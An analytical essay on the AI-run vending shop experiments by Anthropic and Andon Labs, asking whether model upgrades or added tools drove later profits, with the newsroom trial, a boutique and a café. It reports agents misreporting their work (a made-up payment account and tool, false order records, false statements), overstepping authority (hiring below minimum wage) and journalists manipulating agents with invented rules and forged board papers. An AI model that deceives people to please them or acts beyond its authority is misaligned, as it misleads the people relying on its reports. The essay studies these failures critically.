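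The Happy Hour loss was on paper. When someone asked whether the event was financially viable, the agent sent Andon Labs an urgent request for guidance. It estimated that it had taken on orders that would cost about $493,000 to fill, against $40 of revenue, yet it still listed Ben's $1,000 as a major injection of cash. It later cancelled orders from the Happy Hour.

The agent could evidently estimate its costs once someone prompted it to, so a lack of information was probably not the main problem. Displaying purchase costs would not have helped much with Ben either, because store credit has no purchase price. A software rule that no customer can receive more credit than he has paid for would have stopped the sale. That would be a scaffold fix, but a better model should have seen the problem without it.

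The safety report therefore counts against the idea that Sonnet 4 was enough to rescue the shop. Sonnet 4 was newer than the phase-one model and had a scaffold that Andon Labs had been improving for months, yet one Sonnet 4 agent nearly gave away $49,000. The report is much weaker evidence against the scaffold, because we don't know which of the later tools this agent had. It also can't show what Sonnet 4.5 would have done in the same position.

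The seven machines were spread over several companies, so these results aren't Anthropic's alone. One machine, the "Grokbox", stood in the offices of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Andon Labs anonymised its examples and didn't identify the office where the Happy Hour took place. The shop's name doesn't show where an example came from either. Anthropic says Claudius chose to call its business "Vendings and Stuff", but in the safety report an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, uses the same name.

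The deployment with the chief executive looks like Anthropic's, because its agents ran on Sonnet 4 and its chief executive talked of building an "empire", as Seymour Cash did. But Andon Labs doesn't confirm the match. The finding that no agent had made a meaningful profit should cover Claudius even if the examples came from other deployments, although it may refer to total profit since opening. In that case, Claudius could already have been making a small weekly profit in August while still recovering its losses from the spring.

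If Claudius was still struggling at the end of August, the steady profits began only about five weeks later. The manager agent had probably been at work for some time by then, and if so, adding it was not enough. Sonnet 4.5 came out during those weeks, but Anthropic does not say when Claudius switched to it, and visible purchase costs, the browser or the required checks may have arrived in the same period. The dates therefore don't show whether the model or the new structure contributed more to the profits, although The Decoder put its account of the new tools and procedures under a heading that ranks structure above raw intelligence.

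## Checking each added part against the failure it was meant to fix

We can't tell from the dates whether the model or the scaffold caused an improvement, but we sometimes can from individual mistakes, because different fixes have different effects. If Claudius lost money by quoting prices it hadn't looked up, a rule that makes it look them up should bring its quotes closer to what suppliers charge and its delivery promises closer to what they can manage. A new laser etcher or customers losing interest would not make those delivery promises more realistic.

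For each early failure, we can ask whether the added part could have prevented it, whether the published record shows that it did, and whether a better model could have prevented it without the added part. The answers are mostly evidence about the improvement claim. The diagnosis holds only if Sonnet 3.7 would also have used the part properly, and Anthropic gave no figures for that model with the later tools.

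In the table, a link is strong if the part acts at the point where the mistake happened and there is a recorded change that other causes would not easily produce. A link is weak if something else could explain the change equally well, and untestable if nobody published an observation that could count for or against the link.

| Early failure | Added part | Link |
|---|---|---|
| Selling stock below cost | Purchase costs always visible | Weak |
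| Quoting prices and delivery times without research | Required checks, with a web browser | Strong |
| Unpaid orders | Payment links | Untestable |
| Forgotten customers and orders | CRM software | Weak |
| Unwise discounts and gifts | Prompts | Strong for a reminder at the right moment, weak for a standing instruction |
| Unwise discounts and gifts | Manager agent | Weak |
| Identity episode | None aimed at it | Untestable |

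### Prices and delivery times

Claudius mispriced things in two ways. It sold stock for less than it had paid, and it quoted prices for special orders before buying the items. An inventory system that always shows the purchase cost can prevent the first mistake but not the second, because an item has no purchase cost until Claudius buys it. For special orders, Claudius needs a way to look up the supplier's current price and a reason to do so.

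Anthropic made purchase costs visible to Claudius to reduce sales at a loss, and it found that Claudius became much better at setting prices that left a margin. But it did not report how many items sold below cost before and after the change, or describe a case in which Claudius saw a cost and raised a price. The shop's own branded hats kept selling at a loss, and Anthropic was not entirely sure why. An agent can ignore a displayed cost more easily than it can ignore software that rejects any price below cost, but Anthropic does not mention having such software.

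The evidence for the required checks is better. Anthropic reports that they tended to make prices higher and waits longer. Many things could raise prices, including customers who no longer haggle, but they seem less likely to make Claudius promise later deliveries. Checking with a supplier would naturally do that.

Even here, the evidence is Anthropic's general impression, not a count. A newer model might also have done the research without a rule requiring it. In 2026 Axel Backlund told Latent Space that Claudius, by then on the latest Sonnet model, had become better at not quoting prices that were too low. But in August 2025, when several of its agents ran on Sonnet 4, Andon Labs listed overly optimistic price estimates as a common mistake. Its report doesn't give enough detail to tell whether those agents lacked the required checks, which would mean Sonnet 4 alone had not solved the problem,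 or had checks that were not working well.

Anthropic ranks the procedures among its most effective changes and compares them to bureaucracy, which gives a workplace institutional memory. The comparison fits phase one, when Claudius decided to end discount codes but did not keep to it for long. Unlike a decision made in conversation, a rule in the standing instructions reaches the model every time it runs, and it applies before the shop quotes a price, when the loss can still be avoided.

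Agents may need this even for rules they wrote themselves. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes Luna, the agent in charge of a San Francisco shop that Andon Labs operates. Luna had forgotten its own policy and needed a reminder before it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts.

The procedures also can't account for all of the improvement, because they depend on the tools. A search tool alone was not enough in phase one, but a rule to check delivery times would be useless to an agent that could not look them up. Anthropic says the research tools also helped a lot. The rule and the tools therefore interact, as the two upgrades do in world C.

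Anthropic writes of "forcing" Claudius to follow procedures, but it describes a prompt that told Claudius to double-check. It does not mention software that held back a quote until the check was complete. If there was none, the procedure worked only as far as the model obeyed it, and the same prompt would have worked better with a more obedient model. To diagnose the cause, we would need to know whether Sonnet 3.7 would have obeyed it too.

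### Payment links and customer records

Anthropic hoped the payment links would protect Claudius from customers who never paid. The links might also have prevented Claudius from making up a Venmo account, as it did in phase one, because software creates each link and the model doesn't have to supply an account name.

All this is plausible, but Anthropic did not publish the number of unpaid orders in either phase or say whether Claudius always waited for the money. A more careful model could also have managed without the links. Claudius took Venmo payments in phase one, so it could have required payment before placing an order.

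The CRM software addressed a problem Anthropic had described in June 2025, when it called learning and memory substantial challenges for Claudius. The software keeps a record of each customer and order after the conversation about it no longer fits in the context window. But Anthropic did not report whether Claudius forgot fewer customers once it had the software. The parallel branches would also have reduced forgetting, as would a newer model that used long histories better.

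Keeping records also doesn't help if the agent writes false entries. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a later Andon Labs agent, Vendo, which had to buy supplies for a conference while about 25 Fortune editors and reporters tested it. Under dozens of simultaneous requests, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded that it had obtained items when it hadn't. It then rushed to order everything the night before, and the goods only just arrived in time. Lichtenberg doesn't say what record-keeping tools Vendo had, so the case doesn't show that CRM software fails. But better storage would have kept the false entries without correcting them.

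### Prompts against discounts

The best evidence that prompts can curb discounts is Andon Labs' finding that reminders of the profit goal helped its agents resist exploitative requests. The model and tools were the same before and after a reminder, so this finding comes closer to isolating a cause than the profit figures do, although Andon Labs reports it from experience and gives no counts.

Standing instructions did less well, since the same agents gave discounts that their instructions explicitly forbade. Anthropic later found that better prompts helped, but it says customers had also begun to tire of asking, which helped too. The new models may also have contributed. A reminder may work better than a standing rule because it arrives just as the agent is deciding, while the rule competes with hundreds of friendly messages. But if a person has to send the reminder, the shop still isn't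 running autonomously.

### The manager agent

Andon Labs tried to supply that pressure automatically with a manager agent, Seymour Cash. Lukas Petersson told Latent Space that the company created it because Claudius wasn't putting money first, and prompted it very hard to care about profit. Seymour Cash had a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back to it in a shared Slack channel.

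In one message that Anthropic reproduces, the manager congratulates Claudius on revenue of $408.75, which was 208 per cent of the target, and says that the manager must approve all financial decisions. The manager also forbids any margin under 50 per cent, so a price must be at least twice the cost. The branded hats later went on sale below that margin, so either the rule was no longer in force or nobody applied it.

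The message then compares revenue of $2,649.20 with the $15,000 goal and gives the remaining gap as $12,287.25. The correct figure is $12,350.80. The $63.55 error did no harm in a pep talk, but it is discouraging in an agent whose job was to monitor the finances.

The manager is the only addition with its own before-and-after figures. After it arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of items given away halved. It denied over a hundred requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, so it refused roughly one in nine.

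If Claudius had proposed as many discounts as before and the manager had refused one in nine of them, discounts would have fallen by about 11 per cent. Refusals could explain the whole 80 per cent fall only if they were heavily concentrated on discounts. For example, if Claudius made 900 requests, 125 of them for discounts, and the manager refused 100 of those and nothing else, discounts would drop from 125 to 25, or by 80 per cent. The other 775 approvals would be for refunds, credits and gifts.

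If the refusals were spread more evenly, something other than the refusals caused most of the fall in discounts. Claudius may have proposed fewer discounts because it had to ask for approval, which would still be an effect of the manager. But the better prompts may have had the same effect, or customers may have stopped asking for discounts.

The shop also gave more away in other forms, as the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Anthropic points out that both meant giving up the revenue entirely, while a discount gives up only part of the price. It published no starting amounts, so the percentages don't show whether the shop gave away less overall. The two shops in the next table are invented, and each gives away $1,000 a month before the manager arrives.

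| | Change | Shop 1 before | Shop 1 after | Shop 2 before | Shop 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts | down 80% | $600 | $120 | $200 | $40 |
| Free items | down 50% | $200 | $100 | $200 | $100 |
| Refunds | tripled | $100 | $300 | $300 | $900 |
| Store credits | doubled | $100 | $200 | $300 | $600 |
| Total | | $1,000 | $720 | $1,000 | $1,640 |

The same percentages save Shop 1 $280 a month and cost Shop 2 an extra $640. If D, G, R and C are the starting amounts for discounts, free items, refunds and credits, the total changes by

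−0.8D − 0.5G + 2R + C

The shop saves money only if 0.8D + 0.5G is greater than 2R + C. Each dollar of initial refunds cancels the savings on $2.50 of initial discounts. A shop that had rarely given refunds could triple them and still save money.

This calculation assumes that the average discount or refund stayed the same size, because Anthropic reported how many there were but not what they cost. It also ignores any growth in the number of sales. If that number doubled over the same period, for instance because of the new machines, then twice as many credits would mean no change per sale, while refunds per sale would be up by half and discounts per sale down by 90 per cent. Some refunds are also owed rather than generous. A shop that fails to deliver an order owes the customer the money, and if it never bought the goods, it loses only the margin it had hoped for.

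Anthropic concluded that the manager wasn't much help and might have been a hindrance, and that the business may have started to make money in spite of it. The company's video gives a slightly more favourable account. According to Learning Library's *When AI Runs a Vending Business*, a transcript of that video, the business stabilised after the new agents arrived and their underlying architecture changed, and it made a modest amount of money in the second part of the experiment. This doesn't contradict the written report, because it credits the agents and the architecture together, but a viewer could easily conclude that the manager had helped.

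### Conversations that lasted all night

The manager also brought a new kind of failure. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke to find that the two agents had been talking all night about "eternal transcendence". In one message the manager celebrated going from $0 to $527, plus an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents", in 12 hours and 47 minutes. Claudius replied that this was the absolute pinnacle of achievement. Petersson recalls that when Andon Labs analysed the agents' messages, one cluster had labels such as "religious" and "existential".

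The tendency seems to come from the model. Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that Claude models also became very emotional in the simulated shop, which had no manager. Haiku, a smaller Claude model, used almost religious language there. Backlund remembered talk of a "quantum state collapse" and a plan to sue a supplier in an "ultimate thermonuclear" small claims filing. Anthropic compares the night-long exchanges to the "spiritual bliss attractor state" discussed in its Claude 4 documentation.

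The scaffold made things worse by giving two copies of such a model a private channel with nothing to interrupt them. Phase one could not have failed this way, because Claudius had no other agent to talk to. More aggressive prompting eventually solved the problem, so part of the phase-two work went into fixing a failure that the new scaffold had made possible.

Andon Labs found that in extreme cases the grand language created such a sense of urgency that agents stopped using their tools efficiently. One chief executive agent running on Sonnet 4, probably the one at Anthropic, had to wait for Andon Labs' staff to handle customers' refund requests by hand. After about half an hour without an answer, it was writing in capital letters about a nuclear payment apocalypse in its reasoning and filling its records with practically meaningless notes and tasks.

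### Why a second copy was a poor supervisor, and Clothius a better colleague

Backlund says the manager was strict at first, but Claudius would explain that a customer was in a difficult situation and deserved a discount, and the manager would agree to an exception. After enough messages, he says, the two held the same view. Anthropic thinks it makes sense that the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots, since both ran on the same model.

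Suppose Claudius wrongly accepts 30 out of 100 bad deals. A supervisor that also misses 30 per cent of bad deals would let through 9 of those 30 if its errors were independent of Claudius's, and all 30 if it missed exactly the same deals. Two agents running on the same model probably fall somewhere in between, though nobody has measured where.

Petersson's hypothesis is that both agents are helpful assistants "deep down", whatever their prompts say. When they talk to each other for hours, their own words fill the context and crowd out everything external, and they drift back towards their trained behaviour. A simpler explanation that would also fit is that the manager mostly heard Claudius's side. Claudius presented the customer's hardship, and no one argued for the shop's financial interests.

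A check can be useful even if it runs on the same model as the agent it checks. Andon Labs' reminders worked on agents that had just been making the mistake, so the same model can recognise a bad deal when asked the right question. A manager that saw only the purchase cost and the proposed price, and had to answer yes or no, might have refused more often than one that chatted with Claudius all night. Anthropic does not report trying this or running the manager on a different model.

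Clothius, the merchandise agent, probably ran on the same family of models too, but Anthropic considers it the more successful addition. The company credits the clear separation of roles, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Clothius also had tools that Claudius lacked, for placing a customer's image on an object and ordering the result. It took over a whole class of requests from Claudius, while the manager added a conversation to decisions that Claudius was already making. Clothius also had to meet the customer's specification, a standard that came from outside the two agents' conversation.

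It is hard to say how much the separation itself contributed. Many of Clothius's products made a decent profit, but people were keen to buy them, and Claudius might have sold the same stress balls just as profitably if it had had the design tools. To test whether the separation helped, Andon Labs would have to compare one agent that has all the tools with two agents that share them. Backlund says the firm hasn't explored such arrangements enough.

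By 2026, with both agents on a newer Sonnet model, the manager had shifted to new projects such as a mystery box, while Claudius dealt with everyday requests. Backlund says the shop has less need for a strict manager now that Claudius quotes better prices, which suggests that a better model can partly replace the manager agent.

Dividing the work also created a coordination problem. The manager once told Claudius not to buy an item because the manager would buy it instead, but Claudius had already started the checkout and didn't see the message in time. Claudius then announced the purchase just below that message. The manager replied that they would have to talk about Claudius's job, as this was the third time.

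### The identity episode

Anthropic never identified what made Claudius believe it was a person, so it had no obvious part to add. Several changes might have helped by accident. The parallel branches gave the agent less crowded histories, and the newer models may have been steadier over long periods. In the video, one speaker says the team had misjudged how bad agents were at noticing when something was weird, and that helping them notice keeps them in their role. No one in the transcript connects this lesson to a particular tool.

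Anthropic reports no second episode of the same kind, but one episode is too few to show that the rate fell. Suppose such episodes happen at random in an unaltered shop, once a year on average. The chance of at least one in the first month would be about 8 per cent, so phase one would have been unlucky, but not extraordinarily so. The chance of none in the following eight months would be about 51 per cent, even with no changes to the shop. If the true rate were once a month, eight months without an episode would be very strong evidence of a change, but we can't tell from one episode which rate is closer to the truth.

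A related problem did continue. According to the video, Claudius had become worried overnight that Andon Labs wasn't responding fast enough, and wrote to Backlund to end the partnership. The payment crisis in the August report also began with an agent waiting for Andon Labs' staff. The later agent did not claim to be human, but in both cases the agent spiraled after hearing nothing from people it relied on. If the August agent was the one at Anthropic, neither Sonnet 4 nor that summer's scaffold had removed this weakness.

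### Whether training to be helpful caused the failures

In both of its reports, Anthropic also suspects that many of the agents' problems came from their training to be helpful, which has little to do with missing tools. It writes that they made business decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". If so, the phase-one failures came mainly from the model, and the scaffold was a way of working around them.

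The discount codes fit this well. In the video, an employee recalls convincing Claudius that he was Anthropic's "preeminent legal influencer" and getting a code that gave his followers ten per cent off. When someone used the code to buy something expensive, Claudius gave the employee a free tungsten cube. Colleagues then claimed to be influencers too. Better information about costs might have reduced the losses, but Claudius hardly needed a new tool to doubt the employee's claim.

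Andon Labs saw the same eagerness elsewhere. One agent on Sonnet 4 tried to write to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing new algorithms because a customer had pretended to have $1 million to spend on them, but a human reviewer stopped the email. An agent on OpenAI's GPT-5 behaved similarly. It falsely told Backlund that it had a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts, and made up a name and settings for the tool when he asked for details. Andon Labs says that in practically every case of deception it found, an agent was making something up to please a customer.

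Models from two developers behave alike, which supports the training explanation, since both companies train their models to be useful assistants. A model without the habit would be more convincing evidence. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* describes a possible example in Claude Opus 4.6, a later model that avoided paying refunds in the simulated shop and earned far more than its rivals. This suggests that language models are not inherently eager to give money away, though the simulation did not include colleagues asking for favours on Slack.

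The phase-two mishaps provide more mixed evidence. In one, a product engineer asked Claudius to agree in advance on a price for a large quantity of onions in January. The manager responded enthusiastically and proposed $0.65 a pound for 400 pounds, or $260. The shop would pay the customer the difference if the price rose and collect the difference if it fell. At $0.80 a pound, for example, the shop would have owed $60. The manager did not ask for a fee to take on this risk.

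Another employee pointed out that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 prohibits such contracts in the United States, and the manager cancelled the plan with an apology. The manager's enthusiasm looks like a wish to please, but few human shopkeepers would know the law either. A sensible one might still have asked why a snack shop should bet on the price of onions. A required legal check for unusual contracts could have caught the problem, so the case also supports the explanation that procedures were missing.

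The security job offer supports the training explanation least. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius first wanted to message the thieves and demand payment, although it didn't know who they were. It then tried to hire the employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. When a colleague objected that Claudius had no authority to employ anyone, it answered that the manager would have had to approve the hire anyway. An agent that was merely too nice would have offered better pay. Claudius misjudged what it could do and what it was allowed to do, which a better model or a clear list of its powers might have prevented.

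The episode of the imposter chief executive shows Claudius's credulity more than its generosity. During the vote on the manager's name, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague persuaded Claudius without evidence that a whole part of the organisation had voted for it. The name then became "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. Anthropic says the project's overseers had to take back control, while Petersson remembers Mihir resigning the next day. The Decoder writes that Claudius took power from Seymour Cash, but by Anthropic's account Cash had not yet started work.

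The vote was under way by mid-August 2025, about six weeks before the public release of Sonnet 4.5, so we can probably learn little about that model from the episode. It also isn't evidence against the manager, which had not yet been added. A ballot tool that accepted one vote per verified employee would have prevented most of the chaos, however trusting the agent was.

The training explanation is consistent with the fact that prompts reduced the discounting without anyone retraining a model for the shop. A loss can have two causes, and removing either one could have prevented it. A model less eager to please might have refused the discount under the original prompt, and the eager model might have refused it under a firmer one. If so, the training and the weak prompt were both necessary for the loss in Tian and Pearl's sense. The success of prompts shows that the habit was manageable, but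 it doesn't show where the habit came from.

How far a remedy spreads is a better test of the two explanations. A prompt against discounts mainly stops discounts, while an agent with less desire to please should also resist requests that nobody had thought to forbid. Anthropic's staff later tried to get gold bars below the market price and proposed contracts for onions. The company found that Claudius was much better at honest trade but still easy for some of its testers to exploit. We would expect roughly this result if the procedures fixed the routine work but the eagerness to please remained. However, a newer model that was better at research and just as eager to please would have produced the same pattern.

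## Trying the upgraded shopkeeper in other places

By late 2025 Claudius was doing better with Anthropic's employees, who had been testing it for months and were losing interest in some of their tricks. It might have done differently with other customers or in another kind of business. In November 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs tried Claudius in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, and in 2026 Andon Labs put new agents in charge of a San Francisco boutique and a Stockholm café.

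### The newsroom trial

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms linked to AI, dates the installation to mid-November. The Journal's Joanna Stern looked after the machine for three weeks, and her article about the trial also ran in the Greek newspaper To Vima. The shop was a cabinet with a refrigerator and a touch screen. It had no sensors or door locks, so Claudius had only the information people gave it, and Stern had to shelve and log the stock herself.

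Version one ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the phase-one model. While only a handful of Stern's colleagues could message it, Claudius stuck to its rules. Then she let in nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a free-for-all that was supposed to last a day. Rob Barry, the director of data journalism, then told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule, which he had made up, and had to stop charging for goods. Claudius cut every price to zero.

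Around the same time, Claudius approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red. The newsroom returned the PlayStation, so the final loss may have been smaller. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* attributes the loss to the full three weeks. In Stern's account, the loss came before the upgrade, and she gives no separate figure for the period after it.

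After a week, Anthropic and Andon Labs switched to version two, with Sonnet 4.5 and the manager agent, Seymour Cash. The manager ended the free promotion, and Claudius went back to refusing price cuts and special orders. Long returned with a forged document describing the business as a public-benefit corporation, a type of company that pursues a stated social purpose as well as profit. The stated purpose included fun for the Journal's staff. She had also forged notes of a board meeting that suspended the manager's approval powers and stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius told the manager, and after the two agents discussed it, the manager accepted the forged decision and everything became free again.

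### Why the two versions are hard to compare

The same newsroom tried an old set-up and then a new one, but the model and the scaffold changed together, as they had in the office shop, so the comparison can't separate their effects. Stern mentions the manager but doesn't describe the other tools in either version. If version one already had phase two's visible purchase costs and required price checks, it was close to one of the two missing shops, the old model with the new scaffold, and its collapse would count against the sufficiency claim. If it had only the plain phase-one tools, it mostly repeated phase one with more difficult customers.

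Version two also ran second, taking over a shop where everything was already free and customers had practised for a week. Both probably made it look worse than it would have in a fresh newsroom. It also ran for about two weeks, twice as long as version one, so it had more time to fail.

Forging corporate papers takes more effort than inventing a rule, which suggests that version two was harder to fool. But Long could stage a boardroom coup only because the shop now had a chief executive to overthrow. Adding the chief executive may have made the shop stricter and also given her a new way to manipulate it.

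Logan Graham of Anthropic told Stern that earlier models would have done far worse and that even this chaos was enormous progress. He may be right, but the trial can't confirm it. The trial does show that the newer model and the manager together were not enough to protect the shop from adversarial customers, though we can't estimate from one collapse how often such a shop would collapse. Graham also said the model had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic offers to the public, so an ordinary Claude model might have resisted longer.

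We also can't tell from the collapse what was still missing. A better model might have doubted the documents, but it wouldn't have mattered whether the agents believed them if the scaffold had accepted policy changes only from named people at Andon Labs, through a channel customers couldn't use.

### Was a full context window to blame?

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested to Stern that Claudius might have gone wrong because its context window filled up. A model loses track of its goals more easily as instructions, conversations and history accumulate. This explanation fits the first week fairly well, since Claudius was strict with a few customers and became less strict as the messages increased.

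But a bigger crowd would have been more dangerous even to an agent with a perfect memory. If each customer independently has a 5 per cent chance of talking Claudius into making everything free, the chance that at least one of five customers succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. With 70 customers it is 1 − 0.95⁷⁰, or about 97 per cent. One success was enough in the newsroom because the zero prices applied to everybody.

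The forged board papers fit the explanation less well. They were recent, and nothing in Stern's account suggests that the manager had forgotten its orders to make money. It seems to have believed that a higher authority had withdrawn those orders, a mistake an agent could also make in its first conversation of the day. A long history might still have made it less suspicious. Showing the same papers to a newly started manager would be a simple test of this.

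Even if the companies are right, their explanation doesn't establish whether the model or the scaffold was responsible. The size of the window and how well the model uses a long text are properties of the model, but the scaffold controls how much history goes into the window. Andon Labs had split Claudius into parallel branches in phase two, partly to keep conversations apart, but Stern doesn't say whether the newsroom's version had these branches.

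### Good-faith and adversarial customers

Anthropic's own shops were profitable during the same weeks. The Decoder credits this to software updates and tighter controls, but version two in the newsroom also had the newer model and the manager. So the most obvious remaining difference is the customers. Graham called the journalists the most eloquent "red teamers" (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) he had ever seen. Anthropic's employees had once behaved much the same way but had partly lost interest.

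This comparison is also imperfect, because Anthropic had been adjusting its office shop for months, had a merchandise agent there as well, and combined several sites in its profit figures. Still, the contrast suggests that the phase-two result depended on how people treated the shop. Anthropic accepts a limit of this kind, as it claimed improvement in "good-faith business interactions" (quoted in Observer), such as finding an item, pricing it with a margin and completing the sale.

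An upgrade can work and still make little visible difference in a hostile office. Suppose it halves each customer's chance of making the shop collapse, from 5 to 2.5 per cent. With five customers, the risk of a collapse falls from 23 to 12 per cent. With 70, it falls only from 97 to 83 per cent, so most such shops would fail with or without the upgrade. The newsroom's collapse therefore doesn't refute the claim that phase two's changes helped Anthropic's shop, but it does mean that a firm expecting determined tricksters can't rely on Anthropic's profits as a guide.

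### A boutique in San Francisco

Andon Labs opened Andon Market in San Francisco in April 2026. Its agent, Luna, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to SFist. The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) also lists Google models, but it is an AI-generated summary, and SFist's more specific account is probably more reliable. Luna had a $100,000 budget and a corporate credit card. It chose the stock, hired decorators and recruited two full-time workers, while Andon Labs signed the three-year lease and helped with permits.

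Luna failed to schedule anyone for opening day and had to find a worker at the last minute. The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a New York Times report, describes a shop with no price tags, seemingly random stock and far too many candles. The OECD's summary adds that Luna made false statements about its actions and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

Observer reports that soon after the opening, Luna estimated monthly costs at about $14,300 and revenue at $6,000 to $8,000, a shortfall of $6,300 to $8,300. Rent alone was $7,500, about as much as the shop took in. Bloomberg put the early loss at around $13,000, according to the Ukrainian summary in bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*. But Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* says Luna had spent about $13,000, and money spent on stock is lost only if the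 stock doesn't sell.

Luna estimated that the shop needed sales of about $500 a day to break even. That is $15,000 a month, just above the shop's estimated costs, so the estimate makes sense only if those costs already include the goods. If they don't, and half of each sale goes to suppliers, the shop would need around $950 a day. Luna still predicted a profit within three months. In KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the founders call that unlikely.

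The losses are a poor measure of Luna's ability. Nobody gave a human manager the same lease for comparison, and Felix Johnson, the store lead, told Axios that the staff weren't pushing sales and were mainly seeing what went right and wrong. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the shop except as marketing for Andon Labs. Axel Backlund told Observer that Luna had done well at setting prices and handling logistics. If so, Luna also had the better pricing that Anthropic saw in phase two, but it couldn't make up for high rent and badly chosen stock.

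### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened its café in mid-April 2026 with an agent called Mona, which at first ran on Google's Gemini. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona was told to run a profitable café, be friendly and work out the details itself. The agent arranged the electricity and internet, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and hired two baristas.

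Newsbeast's *Καφετέρια στη Στοκχόλμη λειτουργεί με μάνατζερ την… τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* reports that the café had 50 to 80 customers a day in its first week. Backlund told Observer that sales that week were 10,000 kronor, or about $1,068. If the café opened every day, customers spent only 18 to 29 kronor each on average, so many of them may have come mostly to look. Sales reached 44,000 kronor, or about $4,659, after two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). One customer had paid $952 for 300 coffees to give away, and a startup had paid $317 to put its name on a pastry. If the total includes both deals, they made up over a quarter of it.

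The café spent its money quickly. In May The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that it had made more than $5,700 in sales since opening and had under $5,000 left from a budget of over $21,000. Much of the spending was on one-time setup costs, so the fall in cash overstates the café's operating losses.

Mona was bad at ordering. It missed its main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to pay for emergency deliveries, and it placed ten orders with one supplier of disposables within 48 hours. It also bought 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches, according to Andon Labs, as quoted in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026).

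Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the limited context window, saying that Mona completely forgets old orders once they drop out of it. This is a better explanation here than in the newsroom, because ten orders in two days is what you would expect from an agent that can't see its earlier ones. A list of stock and open orders would help, so either Mona didn't have one or didn't check it. But forgetting doesn't explain the eggs, where Mona didn't consider what the kitchen could cook.

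All of these mistakes could have happened with honest customers. The people who bought 300 coffees or named a pastry paid Mona, and the café still spent most of its budget. An agent like this may need customers to act in good faith to make a profit, but that isn't enough when the business has to order fresh food every day.

### Comparing the new businesses with the office shop

The boutique and the café also used a different arrangement of agents. According to Fortune (2026), each business has a lead agent that acts as chief executive, with sub-agents for purchasing, customers and logistics. In the office shop, the manager supervised an agent that was already doing most of that work.

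| | Office shop, late 2025 | Newsroom, version two | Andon Market, April 2026 | Café, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Sonnet 4, then Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini |
| Scaffold | Manager, shopkeeper and merchandise agent | Manager and shopkeeper | Lead agent with sub-agents | Lead agent with sub-agents |
| Business | Snacks and merchandise | Snacks and special orders | Boutique with high rent | Café with fresh food |
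| People doing the physical work | Andon Labs' staff | A journalist | Two shop workers | Two baristas |
| Customers | Employees, less eager to trick it | Journalists trying to break it | The public | The public |
| Result | Weekly profits | Everything free | Costs about twice revenue | Most of the budget gone |

Every new business differs from the office shop in several ways at once, so it is even harder than in phase two to tell what caused the results. The café's losses could come from Gemini, the sub-agents, the bread deliveries or the cost of setting up a kitchen.

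The results are more useful for judging how far phase two's success would extend to other businesses. Anthropic's profits came from a small office shop with customers close by and stock that mostly doesn't spoil. A firm with a similar shop has some reason to expect similar results, but one that must pay commercial rent or order fresh bread has much less reason to, even if it uses a newer model.

### A new model at the same café

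By June, Andon Labs had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at the café. Of these real businesses, the café came closest to changing only the model, since the premises and at least some of the staff stayed the same. In Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), the barista Kajetan Grzelczak says that the earlier Mona was flexible and didn't push, while the new one checked supplies down to the box and asked why a table hadn't ordered cinnamon buns. He believed Andon Labs wanted to see how differently the new model would run the café.

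The change in manner didn't fix Mona's ordering. On the day of the visit, Mona had ordered no cinnamon buns, and most of the menu was unavailable. The article also describes a 5 a.m. delivery to a locked café and a 150-person event that Mona failed to mention to the staff, but it doesn't give a date for either. PYMNTS had already described a 5 a.m. delivery in May, so Gemini may have made that mistake.

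A screen in the café showed 18,486 kronor left of 300,000, a fall of about 94 per cent since 15 March. Nextgov/FCW converts the starting sum to about $28,000, which is more than the budget reported in May. Most of the money had gone before the visit, and some of it before the café opened, so the balance is weak evidence about GPT-5.5.

In November, Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days. On many days it took in no more than it spent on tokens, the units of text that companies charge for when someone uses a model. Kenh14's *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026) says one reason for the poor sales was that Mona stopped ordering fresh food during the summer, after noticing that unsold pastries were going to waste. The only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball, and people who came in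 for lunch walked out again. Kenh14 gets the café's opening date wrong, so its other details may not be reliable.

According to Kenh14, Andon Labs had also moved Mona to a newer OpenAI model by then. We can't conclude that the newer model was worse at the job, because the novelty had worn off and the decision about fresh food probably came before the latest upgrade. Andon Labs could have learned more by putting Gemini back in charge for a few weeks with the same tools, to see whether the duplicate orders and the cinnamon buns returned.

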